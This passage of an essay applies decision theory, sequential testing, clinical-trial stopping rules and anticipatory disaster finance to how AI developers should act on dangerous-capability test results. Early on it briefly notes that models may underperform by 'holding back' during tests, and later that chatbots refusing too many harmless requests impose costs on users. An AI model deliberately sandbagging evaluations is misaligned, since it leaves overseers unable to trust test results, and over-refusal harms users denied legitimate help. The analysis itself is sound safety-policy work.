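In the second row, the test is the same but the model comes from a more capable generation, so the developer starts from a prior of 30 percent. A negative result now leaves a 5.1 percent chance that the model is dangerous, just above the threshold, so it no longer clears the model. A developer that keeps using the same test on more capable models will reach this point even if the test remains just as accurate.

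The third row shows what happens when models underperform, either because the testers prompt them badly or because the models hold back. The test then catches only half of the dangerous models, and even with the lower prior, a model that passes still has a 6.5 percent chance of being dangerous. A test's design can have a similar effect. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that companies often fail to specify whether a novice or an expert would be using the model, and may underestimate the risk if they do not account for experts. In both of these rows, passing the test does not bring the probability of danger below the action threshold, so the developer cannot rule the danger out.

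If a test is weak enough, a developer does better to skip it and put safeguards on every model. With a prior of 10 percent, the expected loss per model is 1 if every model has safeguards and 2 if none do. Following the good test lowers the loss to 0.47, of which 0.27 comes from safeguards on flagged models and 0.20 from dangerous models the test misses. If the catch rate falls to 50 percent, following the test gives a loss of 1.23, which is worse than putting safeguards on every model.

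Pauker and Kassirer identified the range of prior probabilities in which a test is worth using. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. If using the test has no downside, these thresholds are 1.2 percent and 29.6 percent in the example. For the weaker test they are 2.1 percent and 7.8 percent, so that test cannot change the decision for a model with a 10 percent prior.

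### Moving the cut-off and improving the test

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off at which it counts as positive. Signal detection theory describes what that choice can and cannot achieve. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Wherever doctors put the cut-off within that range, they will miss some diseased eyes or flag some normal ones, and usually both.

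Swets and colleagues used breast cancer screening to show how much moving the cut-off can matter. If radiologists call for further examination when the probability of cancer reaches 5 percent, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cut-off to 2 percent might catch 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly alarm 50 of every 100 healthy women. Far more healthy women than ill ones come for screening, so if one woman in a hundred had cancer, each additional cancer found would mean about 200 additional false alarms.

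The same calculation works for the invented AI test. If the scores of safe and dangerous models form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the 90 and 20 percent in the example, the developer can get the following results by moving the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Average cost, 10% prior | Average cost, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
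| High | 80% | 10% | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| As in the example | 90% | 20% | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| Low | 95% | 32% | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Very low | 99% | 58% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| A better test | 95% | 10% | 0.29 | 0.66 |

With a 10 percent prior, the original cut-off is close to the best available. With a 30 percent prior, its expected loss is slightly higher than the loss of 1 from protecting every model, but lowering the cut-off makes the test useful again. The best cut-off is the score whose frequency among dangerous models, divided by its frequency among safe ones, equals ((1 − p)/p) × C/(L − C), where p is the prior. For a 10 percent prior, that ratio is 9/19, or about 0.47, so the developer should flag some scores that are twice as common among safe models as among dangerous ones. For a 30 percent prior, it should flag scores that are up to eight times as common among safe models. A cut-off that was right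 for last year's model can therefore be much too high for this year's if the prior has risen.

Only the better test in the last row reduces both kinds of mistake, because its two curves overlap less. One way to improve a test is to combine several pieces of evidence. Swets and colleagues recommended statistical rules that weight each piece by how well it has predicted known cases. They warned that the pieces must contain independent information, since including the same information twice artificially doubles its effect. Two sets of multiple-choice questions about virology may measure much the same knowledge, in which case low scores on both are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

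Swets and colleagues also noted that a decision-maker with several possible responses can set a separate threshold for each. Suppose that restricting access to the model costs 0.1 and averts a quarter of the loss of 20. Restricting access is then worthwhile once the probability of that loss reaches 2 percent (0.1/5). Full safeguards cost another 0.9 and avert the remaining 15, so they become worthwhile at 6 percent (0.9/15). Between 2 and 6 percent, restricting access alone is the best choice. If full safeguards were the only option, a developer facing a 4 percent risk would do nothing.

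### When nobody knows the figures

The costs and probabilities were given in the example, but a developer has to estimate them. If the loss L is 200 instead of 20, the action threshold falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and passing even the good test is no longer enough to clear a model with a 10 percent prior. Two people who agree about the test result could therefore disagree about what to do because one expects a worse catastrophe.

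The probabilities are no more certain. Richardson assumes that forecasts are reliable, meaning that when forecasters give a 10 percent chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. Weather services can check and correct their forecasts against new results every day, while AI developers have very few confirmed dangerous models against which to check a prior or a catch rate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks for this problem. Such a network splits one probability into several linked ones, such as the chance that an attacker gets access to the model and the chance that the attack then succeeds. This makes it easier to see where experts disagree, but someone still has to estimate each probability.

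The cost-loss rule also minimizes average expense, which is a sensible aim for someone who makes the same decision many times and can absorb the losses. Thompson recognized that a business with little capital might go bankrupt in a run of bad weather before its losses averaged out. Such a business should protect itself more often than C/L implies. Society faces a similar problem with catastrophes from which it might not recover, so it has reason to use a threshold lower than C/L or to count the loss as larger than its monetary value.

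### Precaution and its own risks

The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy, is meant for decisions in which the figures are missing. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The cost-loss rule already implies this, since an action threshold of 5 percent is far below certainty. Stronger versions require precautions whenever nobody can rule out serious harm, so a developer following one would have to apply safeguards to almost every frontier model.

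The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks of their own. A regulator that holds back a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die of the disease the drug would have treated. If the side effects could be serious, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. The objection also applies to AI models, because a model that could help attackers break into hospital computers might also help the hospitals find and fix the weak points first. In the cost-loss rule, this means that C is uncertain too and may be large.

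Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the cases in which the principle applies. He started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too cautious for everyday choices, since anyone who followed it would never cross a road to buy lunch. Gardiner argued that it is reasonable when three conditions hold together: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. He also required the possible outcomes to be realistic. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions, observes that everyone working on it seems to accept that far-fetched fantasies do not justify precaution.

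Gardiner's conditions fit a developer's decision about whether to delay a release by two months fairly well. The probability estimates are poor, an epidemic would be unacceptable, and most of the gains the company and its customers hope for will still be available after the delay. The conditions fit a decision to abandon a line of research much less well, because anyone who expects the research to cure major diseases cares a great deal about the potential gains. Gardiner's version therefore supports temporary and limited measures better than permanent bans. It does not help if both options could end in catastrophe.

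Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, answered Sunstein by requiring that precautions be proportional. The version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it, and among precautions that pass this test, people should prefer those with smaller downsides. To apply the test, they have to decide beforehand how severe a harm and how much evidence would justify a precaution, and then judge the precaution's own harms by the same standard. Suppose the standard is a plausible route to an epidemic. A model that can guide a novice through making a virus meets it, and a two-month delay probably does not, so the principle can consistently require the delay. If someone can describe an equally plausible route from the delay to a disaster of that size, the principle no longer recommends the delay.

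Steel's requirement seems the more useful of the two for drafting a commitment because it specifies what a company should write down: the severity of the harm, the standard of evidence and the least burdensome adequate response. It does not give a probability at which to act, and some critics doubt that any single rule could. *There is no core to precaution* argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that no single formula can capture them all. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses a more technical objection from Martin Peterson, who argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule when stated precisely.

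### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Often the experts can narrow the probability without agreeing on a single figure. In 1989 the economic theorists Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule for such cases, which is to consider a set of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable one. The rule accounts for a familiar pattern in how people bet when one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if they think red is less likely than half there, they should be glad to bet on black. They behave as if they judged a bet on either colour in the second urn by a probability below half.

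To apply the rule, a decision-maker calculates each option's average result under every probability in the set, then picks the option whose worst average is best. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses this way. One condition weakens a standard axiom of rational choice, which says that mixing two options with the same third option should never change which of the two a person prefers. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option has a guaranteed outcome.

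In the earlier example, safeguards cost 1 and avert a loss of 20. If experts' estimates of the danger run from 1 to 8 percent, not acting costs an average of 0.2 at the lowest estimate and 1.6 at the highest, while acting always costs 1. Acting has the lower worst-case average, so the developer should act. A developer that used the midpoint, 4.5 percent, would expect to lose 0.9 by not acting and would leave the safeguards out. When the cost of acting is fixed, the rule amounts to comparing the highest estimate with the action threshold.

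The rule does not always favour safeguards. Suppose a delay might also cause a loss of 20, because defenders would have to do without the model, and experts put the chance of this between 0 and 5 percent. The average loss from acting now is then between 1 and 2. The worst average, 2, is higher than the 1.6 for not acting, so the developer should release the model without delay. The rule therefore takes Sunstein's objection into account, as long as someone estimates the risks on both sides.

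Meteorologists had used a similar method decades earlier. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) describes a "mini-max" strategy, proposed by Gleeson in 1960, which sets upper and lower limits on each forecast probability and picks the decision with the smallest worst-case expense. Carter tested it on forecasts of low cloud for aviation in Seattle from September 1965 to March 1966. The strategy's expenses came to 11.2 percent of the losses that protection could have prevented, compared with 10.3 percent for a strategy that minimized average expense. That is about 9 percent more, a small increase for protection against a run of bad outcomes. Estimates of the danger from an AI model cover a far wider range than short-term weather forecasts, so caution could be much more expensive there.

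Under this rule, the highest credible estimate alone determines what the developer must do. If nine experts say 1 percent and a tenth says 8, the developer has to act as if they had all said 8. Someone therefore has to decide which estimates are credible, and a company that chooses its own experts can lower the highest estimate by leaving out the most pessimistic ones. The rule also gives a company that wants to avoid safeguards a reason to run better tests, because good evidence can lower the highest credible estimate. Using that estimate seems the better policy when the harm would be irreversible and the safeguards are fairly cheap, provided that someone outside the company helps choose the experts.

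### Who pays for each mistake

All of these rules assume that one decision-maker bears both the costs and the losses. Richardson stresses that the right threshold depends on the user, because each person should act when the probability exceeds their own cost-loss ratio. An AI company's ratio is very different from society's. The company pays for the safeguards and loses sales during a delay, and it may permanently lose customers to a competitor. If its model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the loss falls on people who have no connection with the company.

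Suppose the company bears the whole cost of the safeguards and a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Its own loss is then 2 instead of 20, so its action threshold is 50 percent instead of 5 percent. In the worked example, a positive test result raised the probability of danger to 33 percent. Society would want safeguards at that probability, but a company that considered only its own interests would release the model without them.

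In general, the company's threshold is society's threshold multiplied by the company's share of the cost and divided by its share of the loss. Customers and patients sometimes bear part of the cost, because they also lose when a useful model arrives late. If the company bears half, its threshold in the example falls to 25 percent, which is still five times society's. A company that is not careful enough about catastrophes may still be too careful about minor embarrassments, such as a chatbot's offensive answers. The company takes most of the blame for those answers, while its users bear much of the cost of a model that refuses too many harmless requests.

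Staff can honestly settle on the more convenient figure, because they have to choose a prior, a cut-off and a set of experts, and each choice leaves room for judgment. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because the published frameworks give capability thresholds but not the probability at which the company would act. OpenAI does give a rough size for L by defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) still gave it only 20 percent for defining its risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition.

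A law that made companies pay for more of the harm they cause would bring their thresholds closer to society's. But a company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, and the largest catastrophes would cost more than that. Liability alone will leave the company's threshold for those catastrophes too high, and there is a strong case for having someone else set it.

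## Acting now or waiting for a better reading

A developer with an alarming test result can run another test before deciding whether to act. The second test is worth waiting for only if its result could change the decision and little enough harm would happen in the meantime.

### When another test is worth the wait

In the invented example, a positive result raised the probability that the model is dangerous from 10 to 33 percent. Safeguards cost 1 and would avert a loss of 20, so the action threshold is 5 percent. Suppose the developer has a second test that is equally accurate and independent, meaning it does not share the first test's blind spots. Out of 300 models flagged by the first test, 100 are dangerous and 200 are safe. The second test passes 10 of the dangerous models and 160 of the safe ones. Of the 170 models that pass, 5.9 percent are dangerous, which is still above the action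 threshold.

That is still above 5 percent, so the developer should add the safeguards whatever the second test shows. The value of information is how much a decision-maker can expect to reduce the loss by seeing a result before deciding. Here it is zero, so the developer should not wait for the test even if it is free.

Now suppose the safeguards would avert a loss of only 10. The action threshold rises to 10 percent, and a negative result would reverse the decision. If no harm happened during the wait, the developer would put safeguards on the 130 models that the second test flags, at a cost of 130, and would lose 100 from the 10 dangerous models it misses. The total is 230, compared with 300 for protecting every model immediately, so the test saves 70, or about 0.23 per model.

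But the models have no safeguards during the wait. Let f be the share of the harm that would fall before the result arrives. The 100 dangerous models do 1,000 × f of damage while the developer waits, and the 10 that the test misses do another 100 × (1 − f) afterward. With the 130 for safeguards, the total is 230 + 900 × f, which is less than 300 only if f is below 7.8 percent. If the harm would be spread evenly over two years, the result would have to arrive within about eight weeks.

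The next table adds the better test from the previous section, which catches 95 percent of dangerous models and flags 10 percent of safe ones.

| Loss averted | Second test | Probability of danger after a negative result | Waiting pays if the share of harm during the wait is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | As good as the first | 5.9% | Never pays |
| 10 | As good as the first | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 20 | Better | 2.7% | 4.5% |
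| 10 | Better | 2.7% | 14.2% |

A company that wants to postpone safeguards until it has more evidence should be able to say what result would change its mind and by what date it expects to have the evidence.

These figures are calculated as if the developer pays the whole cost of the safeguards on the day it adds them. This is true of some safeguards, such as a more secure building for the computers. Others cost money month by month, because they slow the product down or turn customers away, and the developer can lift them if the second test is negative. Suppose both the cost and the harm are spread evenly over two years, the loss is 10, and the second test takes three months. Keeping the safeguards for the full two years costs 1 per model. Waiting for the second test without them costs about 1.09. Adding them at once and lifting them after a negative result costs about 0.80.

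The temporary safeguards are the better choice because the cost-loss rule also applies to the three months of waiting. The model has a 33 percent chance of being dangerous during that time, far above the 10 percent threshold. Leaving it unprotected makes sense only if much of the cost cannot be recovered.

### Irreversible steps and open options

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out how irreversibility affects decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows what preserving it would be worth. People who preserve the area can still develop it later, but people who develop it cannot restore it if they learn that it was valuable. Preservation therefore has an additional value that a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry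 reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD defines this additional value, called "quasi-option value", as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppose publication would bring benefits of 3, but there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and would cause a loss of 20. The average loss is 2, so publishing today has a net value of 1. Now suppose a study will show conclusively in a few months whether the model is dangerous, and that waiting for it would reduce the benefits to 2.5. A developer that waits will publish only if the model is safe, so the average value of waiting is 90 percent of 2.5, or 2.25. Waiting is therefore more than twice as valuable as publishing today, even though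 publishing today is better than never publishing.

The same reasoning favours pausing a training run over finishing it if a thief could steal the finished model. The developer can save the partly trained model and resume later, losing only time.

But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A company that builds an expensive secure data centre for a model that turns out to be harmless cannot get all its money back. During a long pause, it may also permanently lose staff and customers to a rival. Option value then becomes a reason to delay the precaution, so anyone who uses the argument has to compare how hard each step would be to reverse. Publishing weights is among the hardest steps to reverse and delaying a release by two months is among the easiest, so option value supports withholding the weights much more strongly than it supports delaying the safeguards.

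The value of waiting also depends on how the information arrives. Hanemann (1985) stresses in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of development as time passed, whether or not they developed the land. AI developers, however, learn partly by releasing models, since users find abilities and jailbreaks that testers missed. Waiting does not produce information that a company can get only by releasing a model. In such cases, access through the company's own servers is a good compromise, because the company can watch how people use the model and withdraw access.

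### When expected learning justifies more caution

Irreversibility aside, it is not obvious whether people who expect better evidence soon should be more or less careful today. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies this with a two-period model. People consume a good that may be toxic, and the damage in the second period is proportional to their total consumption up to then, minus whatever has decayed. Before the second period, researchers may learn how toxic the good is. Gollier and colleagues compared two societies that start with the same beliefs, but only one expects the research to produce anything, and worked out which should consume less in the first period.

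A society that expects research to show how serious a danger is will be able to adjust its later consumption to match. It will therefore be better off on average and has less need to make sacrifices now, which supports learning first and acting afterwards. But its future is also more variable, because it will respond strongly to whatever researchers find, and people often save more when their future is more uncertain.

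The balance depends on two properties of people's preferences. Risk aversion measures how much they dislike uncertainty, and prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. If v is the utility of consumption in the second period, absolute risk aversion is A = −v″/v′ and absolute prudence is P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues proved that expected learning justifies more caution today only if P is larger than 2A. This condition is also sufficient for some common forms of utility, for small risks, and for risks with two possible levels of damage.

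For people with constant relative risk aversion γ, absolute risk aversion A is γ/x and absolute prudence P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption x, so P exceeds 2A only if γ is less than 1. If γ equals 1, people value every doubling of their consumption equally, and expected learning has no effect on what they should do today. Economists' estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear which case is typical.

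Gollier and colleagues then added irreversibility by assuming that people cannot remove the toxic product faster than it decays. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, better information reduced the best first-period consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 with irreversibility. With γ at 2, better information raised consumption when people could reverse their choices and had mixed effects when they could not.

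A developer that postpones safeguards because better tests are coming therefore needs a further reason, and so does a critic who wants more caution because the science is unsettled. Often the reason is that a step cannot be reversed. Gollier and Treich (2003) added that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, even where they would be efficient. AI companies have a similar problem, since a company that waits is disadvantaged by the delay while its rivals can learn from the results.

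### Wald's sequential test

If a developer keeps testing, it needs a rule for when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one during the Second World War. According to *Sequential Analysis*, American officials thought it useful enough to keep from the enemy, so he first described it in a restricted report in 1943. He published it in 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

Wald's test uses a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the model is dangerous divided by their probability if it is safe. In the invented example, a positive result is 4.5 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one (90 percent against 20), so it multiplies the ratio by 4.5. A negative result multiplies it by 1/8 (10 percent against 80). The developer stops testing and treats the model as dangerous if the ratio reaches an upper bound, stops testing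 and clears the model if the ratio falls to a lower bound, and otherwise tests again.

The bounds follow from the error rates the developer will tolerate. Suppose it accepts flagging 10 percent of safe models and clearing 2 percent of dangerous ones. Testing should then end at the upper bound for 98 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. That outcome is 98/10, or 9.8, times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so the upper bound is 9.8. Testing should end at the lower bound for 2 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones, so the lower bound is 2/90, or about 0.022. In general, with a false alarm rate of α and a missed alarm rate of β, the bounds are approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α).

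Two positive results raise the ratio to 20.25, and two negative results lower it to 0.016. Either outcome is enough to decide. One of each leaves the ratio at 0.56, not far from where it started, so the developer has to keep testing. If the tests are independent, two are enough to reach a decision for 82 percent of dangerous models and 68 percent of safe ones.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other sequential test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the danger is present or absent. In many cases, Wald's test needs on average at least 50 percent fewer observations than a fixed-length test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*.

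The bounds determine when to stop testing, but not what to do in the meantime. After a single positive result, the ratio is 4.5, which is between the bounds, so Wald's rule calls for another test. But the probability of danger is already high enough to justify safeguards while the developer runs that test.

Wald's test can also go on for a very long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is why the test never became common in clinical trials. If the true effect of a treatment lies between the two hypotheses, the evidence may not reach either bound. The same would happen with a model whose ability is close to the capability threshold, the kind that developers find hardest to judge.

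### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have a more practical version of sequential testing. They usually conclude that a treatment works if chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 5 percent of the time. A trial can last for years, and researchers want to look at the results early so that, if the treatment is saving lives, patients in the comparison group can get it as soon as possible. But each look is another opportunity for a large difference to appear by chance. Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that if researchers look five times and stop at the first result below 5 percent, they will wrongly declare success in 14.2 percent of trials of a useless treatment. With 100 looks, the figure is 37.4 percent. It rises more slowly than it would if each look used only new data, because every look includes the patients from earlier ones.

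Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The table gives the two best-known corrections for five equally spaced looks, with thresholds from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.58% | 2.28% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.58% | 4.17% |
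| False positives overall | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's rule gives a trial a better chance of stopping early if the effect is large. The O'Brien-Fleming rule makes it very hard to stop early, when there is little data and the results are unstable, and keeps the final threshold close to the usual 5 percent. Later methods let researchers change how often and when they check the data, provided the results so far do not influence when they check.

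*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from the brain after a stroke. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients and first analyse the results after a quarter of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. Chance alone would have produced a benefit that large about 0.4 percent of the time, below the 1.25 percent limit for that analysis, and the researchers stopped enrolling.

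Some trials require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. The protocol for one trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, sets the first boundary at 2.37 standard errors from no effect for harm and 4.33 for benefit. The researchers could therefore consider stopping before they had definitive proof that a drug was harmful.

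An independent board usually sees the results first. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline, recommends that the board's members come from outside the company paying for the trial, have no conflicts of interest and play no other part in the trial. The company, the doctors and the patients should not see how the treatments compare while the trial is running, because it could change whom the doctors enrol or whether patients stay. The board treats a boundary as strong guidance and also considers side effects and anything else it knows about the trial. Stopping early leaves less evidence about safety and tends to exaggerate the benefit.

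*An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* found that even in medicine, 24 of 68 published trials with planned early looks at the data did not disclose their stopping rules.

### Repeated tests and slow studies in AI

The corrections guard against a drug company finding the positive result it hopes for by chance. An AI company that wants to release a model hopes for a negative result, so repeated testing makes a false negative more likely. In the invented example, a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing the test. If the developer adjusts the test and tries again after each failure, for up to three attempts in total, the model's chance of passing rises to 27 percent.

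The remedy is to count every result. Suppose a model has a 10 percent prior probability of being dangerous, and it is flagged twice and then passes. Someone who saw only the last result would put the probability of danger at 1.4 percent, while someone who counted all three would put it at 22 percent. Developers can borrow the habit of writing down in advance how many times they will test and what they will conclude from each pattern of results. They could also send outsiders the results as the tests run, which would make it harder to drop an inconvenient one. They can copy the unequal boundaries of the chloroquine trial by requiring less evidence to add safeguards than to remove them.

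The FDA guideline warns that trial designs with early looks at the data may be a poor choice when patients enrol quickly and results arrive slowly, because most patients will have joined before anyone can act on the findings. AI developers face a severe form of this problem because AI abilities can grow during a study, whereas a drug stays the same. If an ability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, it will have grown eightfold by the end of a year-long study, such as a laboratory trial with novices.

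A positive result from such a study is still useful, because if an old model gave novices dangerous help, its stronger successors probably can too, but a negative result applies only to the old model. Boards that monitor clinical trials often recommend ending a study when its chance of reaching a significant result falls below 10 or 20 percent. An AI developer could likewise end a study when its result can no longer affect any decision.

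The most lasting benefit of a slow study may be that it shows how accurately faster tests measure risk. If novices fail at laboratory work with help from a model that scored well on quick biology questions, the developer has evidence that those questions exaggerate the danger and can recalibrate them for the next model. This is a good reason to fund the study, but it doesn't justify leaving newer models unprotected until the study ends.

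## Preparing the response before the trigger fires

To protect a model while a slow study runs, a developer needs a response that it can start quickly and justify on weak evidence. Halting training is too disruptive for that, so a plan also needs less disruptive steps.

### Several steps of rising cost

One trigger can set off several steps, each with its own action threshold. The figures in the table are invented, and each threshold assumes that the developer takes only that step.

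| Step | Cost | Loss averted if the model is dangerous | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Delayed release | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Halt to training | 8 | 20 | 40% |

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is dangerous. A halt would cause a loss of 8 to avert an average loss of 6, so it is not worthwhile. But delaying the release would avert the same average loss while causing a loss of only 2.

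When steps overlap, the later one has less harm left to prevent. If monitoring already prevents 5 of the 20, a delay prevents only the other 15, and its threshold rises to 13 percent (2/15). A halt adds nothing to a delay if both would prevent the same misuse by customers. It is worth adding only if it reduces dangers that remain during a delay, such as theft of the model or harm the model does inside the company. The plan therefore has to state which danger each step addresses.

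### What disaster relief agencies agree beforehand

Disaster relief agencies have the most developed version of this practice, which they call anticipatory action. An agency agrees beforehand which forecast will release money, what the money will pay for and who will do the work. When that forecast arrives, the agency acts without waiting for the disaster.

Warnings alone often failed to move donors. Forecasters gave 11 months of warning before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) reports that donors had covered only 47 percent of the humanitarian appeal during several months of urgent warnings. Within two months of the famine declaration they had given more than the full amount, but conditions had worsened so much that the agencies nearly doubled their request. The paper cites several reasons for such delays,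 including long debates about strategy, donors' discomfort with paying for something that might not happen, and the lack of anyone responsible for acting on a warning.

A trial of rainfall alerts in England and Wales had a similar weakness. The alerts had three levels, for a 10, 20 or 40 percent chance of extreme rain. Of the emergency responders who received them in 2008 and 2009, 86 percent found them useful but only 59 percent acted on them, and many were still working out their internal plans. In the areas studied, flooding followed only 9 of 36 alerts at the lowest level. Responders said that if fewer than 70 percent of alerts proved correct, they could do no more than raise awareness. That threshold is far too strict for cheap measures, since it treats every measure as if it cost 70 percent of the loss it prevents.

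Coughlan de Perez and colleagues instead match each action to a forecast probability. They add to the cost-loss rule an extra cost, ΔC, for acting "in vain", when no disaster follows. For example, staff may have to return supplies to a warehouse, and the agency may lose credibility. An action is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × ΔC, so the action threshold is (C + ΔC)/(L + ΔC). If an unnecessary delay also damaged an AI developer's customer relationships, at an extra cost of 1, the threshold for delaying a release would rise from 10 percent (2/20) to 14 percent (3/21).

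The fund has to pay for false alarms too. If a flood follows half of the alarms, the agency needs at least twice what the useful actions alone would cost. Donors who accept this from the start have less reason to withdraw after the first false alarm.

### The Red Cross pilot in Uganda

The German Red Cross set aside €100,000 for a pilot in Uganda and €50,000 for one in Togo. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk et al., 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross chose its actions. Its disaster managers discussed what would happen if they acted successfully, failed to act before a flood, or acted in vain. They then estimated how many times out of ten they would be willing to act in vain. About a quarter would not accept a single unnecessary evacuation, so the team dropped evacuation from the plan. The managers agreed they could accept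 acting in vain about half the time for the three actions the team kept.

| Action | Time to complete | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute water containers, soap and chlorine tablets | 4 days | 30 days |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 days | 90 days |
| Move food to storage on high ground | 7 days | 30 days |

The first column of times determines how early the forecast has to come. The Red Cross could meet these times only if it bought supplies and trained volunteers at the start of the flood season. The second column determines when the team may repeat an action and affects what counts as a false alarm. If a flood arrives five days later than forecast, the chlorine tablets are still useful.

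The forecasts came from a global model that nobody had calibrated for the local rivers, and the area had only one gauge with recorded river flow. The trigger fired in November 2015, and the Red Cross distributed supplies in villages northeast of Kampala. *Ugandan early flood warning system triggers pre-disaster humanitarian action* (2015) described this as the first time the International Red Cross had acted before a disaster based on a scientific flood forecast. Flooding followed, but one success cannot show whether the system will act in vain no more than half the time, which was the managers' limit.

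### Readiness and activation in Bangladesh

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) describes two triggers that the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, used on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in July 2020. The readiness trigger required a ten-day forecast giving a more than 50 percent chance that the river would exceed its one-in-five-year flow for three days in a row. It fired on 4 July, and staff began telephoning households to check their details. The activation trigger required a five-day forecast that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. It fired on 11 July, and the first payments went out three days later.

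WFP sent about $53 each to 23,434 households, or about $1.2 million in all. Each payment was enough for roughly two weeks of food. On average, the money arrived a week before the water peaked locally. During the previous year's floods, households had received cash about 100 days after the peak.

The preparations were still incomplete. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that WFP aimed to reach 40,000 households and contacted 38,000. WFP had time to sign a contract with only one of Bangladesh's 16 mobile payment companies, so it left out households without a working account at that company. It could have signed the other contracts before the flood season.

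A readiness trigger has its own action threshold. Suppose preparing safeguards in advance costs an AI developer 0.1 and makes them available two months sooner. If the loss of 20 would fall evenly over two years, those two months account for about 1.67 of it, and preparation is worthwhile once the chance of danger passes 6 percent (0.1/1.67). The alert threshold in an AI framework can serve as a readiness trigger if crossing it commits the company to specific preparations as well as more tests.

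### Evidence that acting early helps

Pople and colleagues compared households that received the cash with similar households that did not, mostly because they lacked an active account with the right company. About three months later, children in recipient households were 5 percent more likely to have eaten three meals the previous day, and respondents' life satisfaction was 19 percent higher. Recipients were also more likely to have moved livestock to safety before the flood.

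The effect on hunger during the flood is less certain. The 2021 paper found that recipients were 36 percent less likely to go a whole day without eating, while the 2026 version gives 62 percent, based on what 1,441 households remembered five months later. WFP had not assigned the cash at random, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The study also could not show whether early cash was better than the same cash later, because the comparison households received none.

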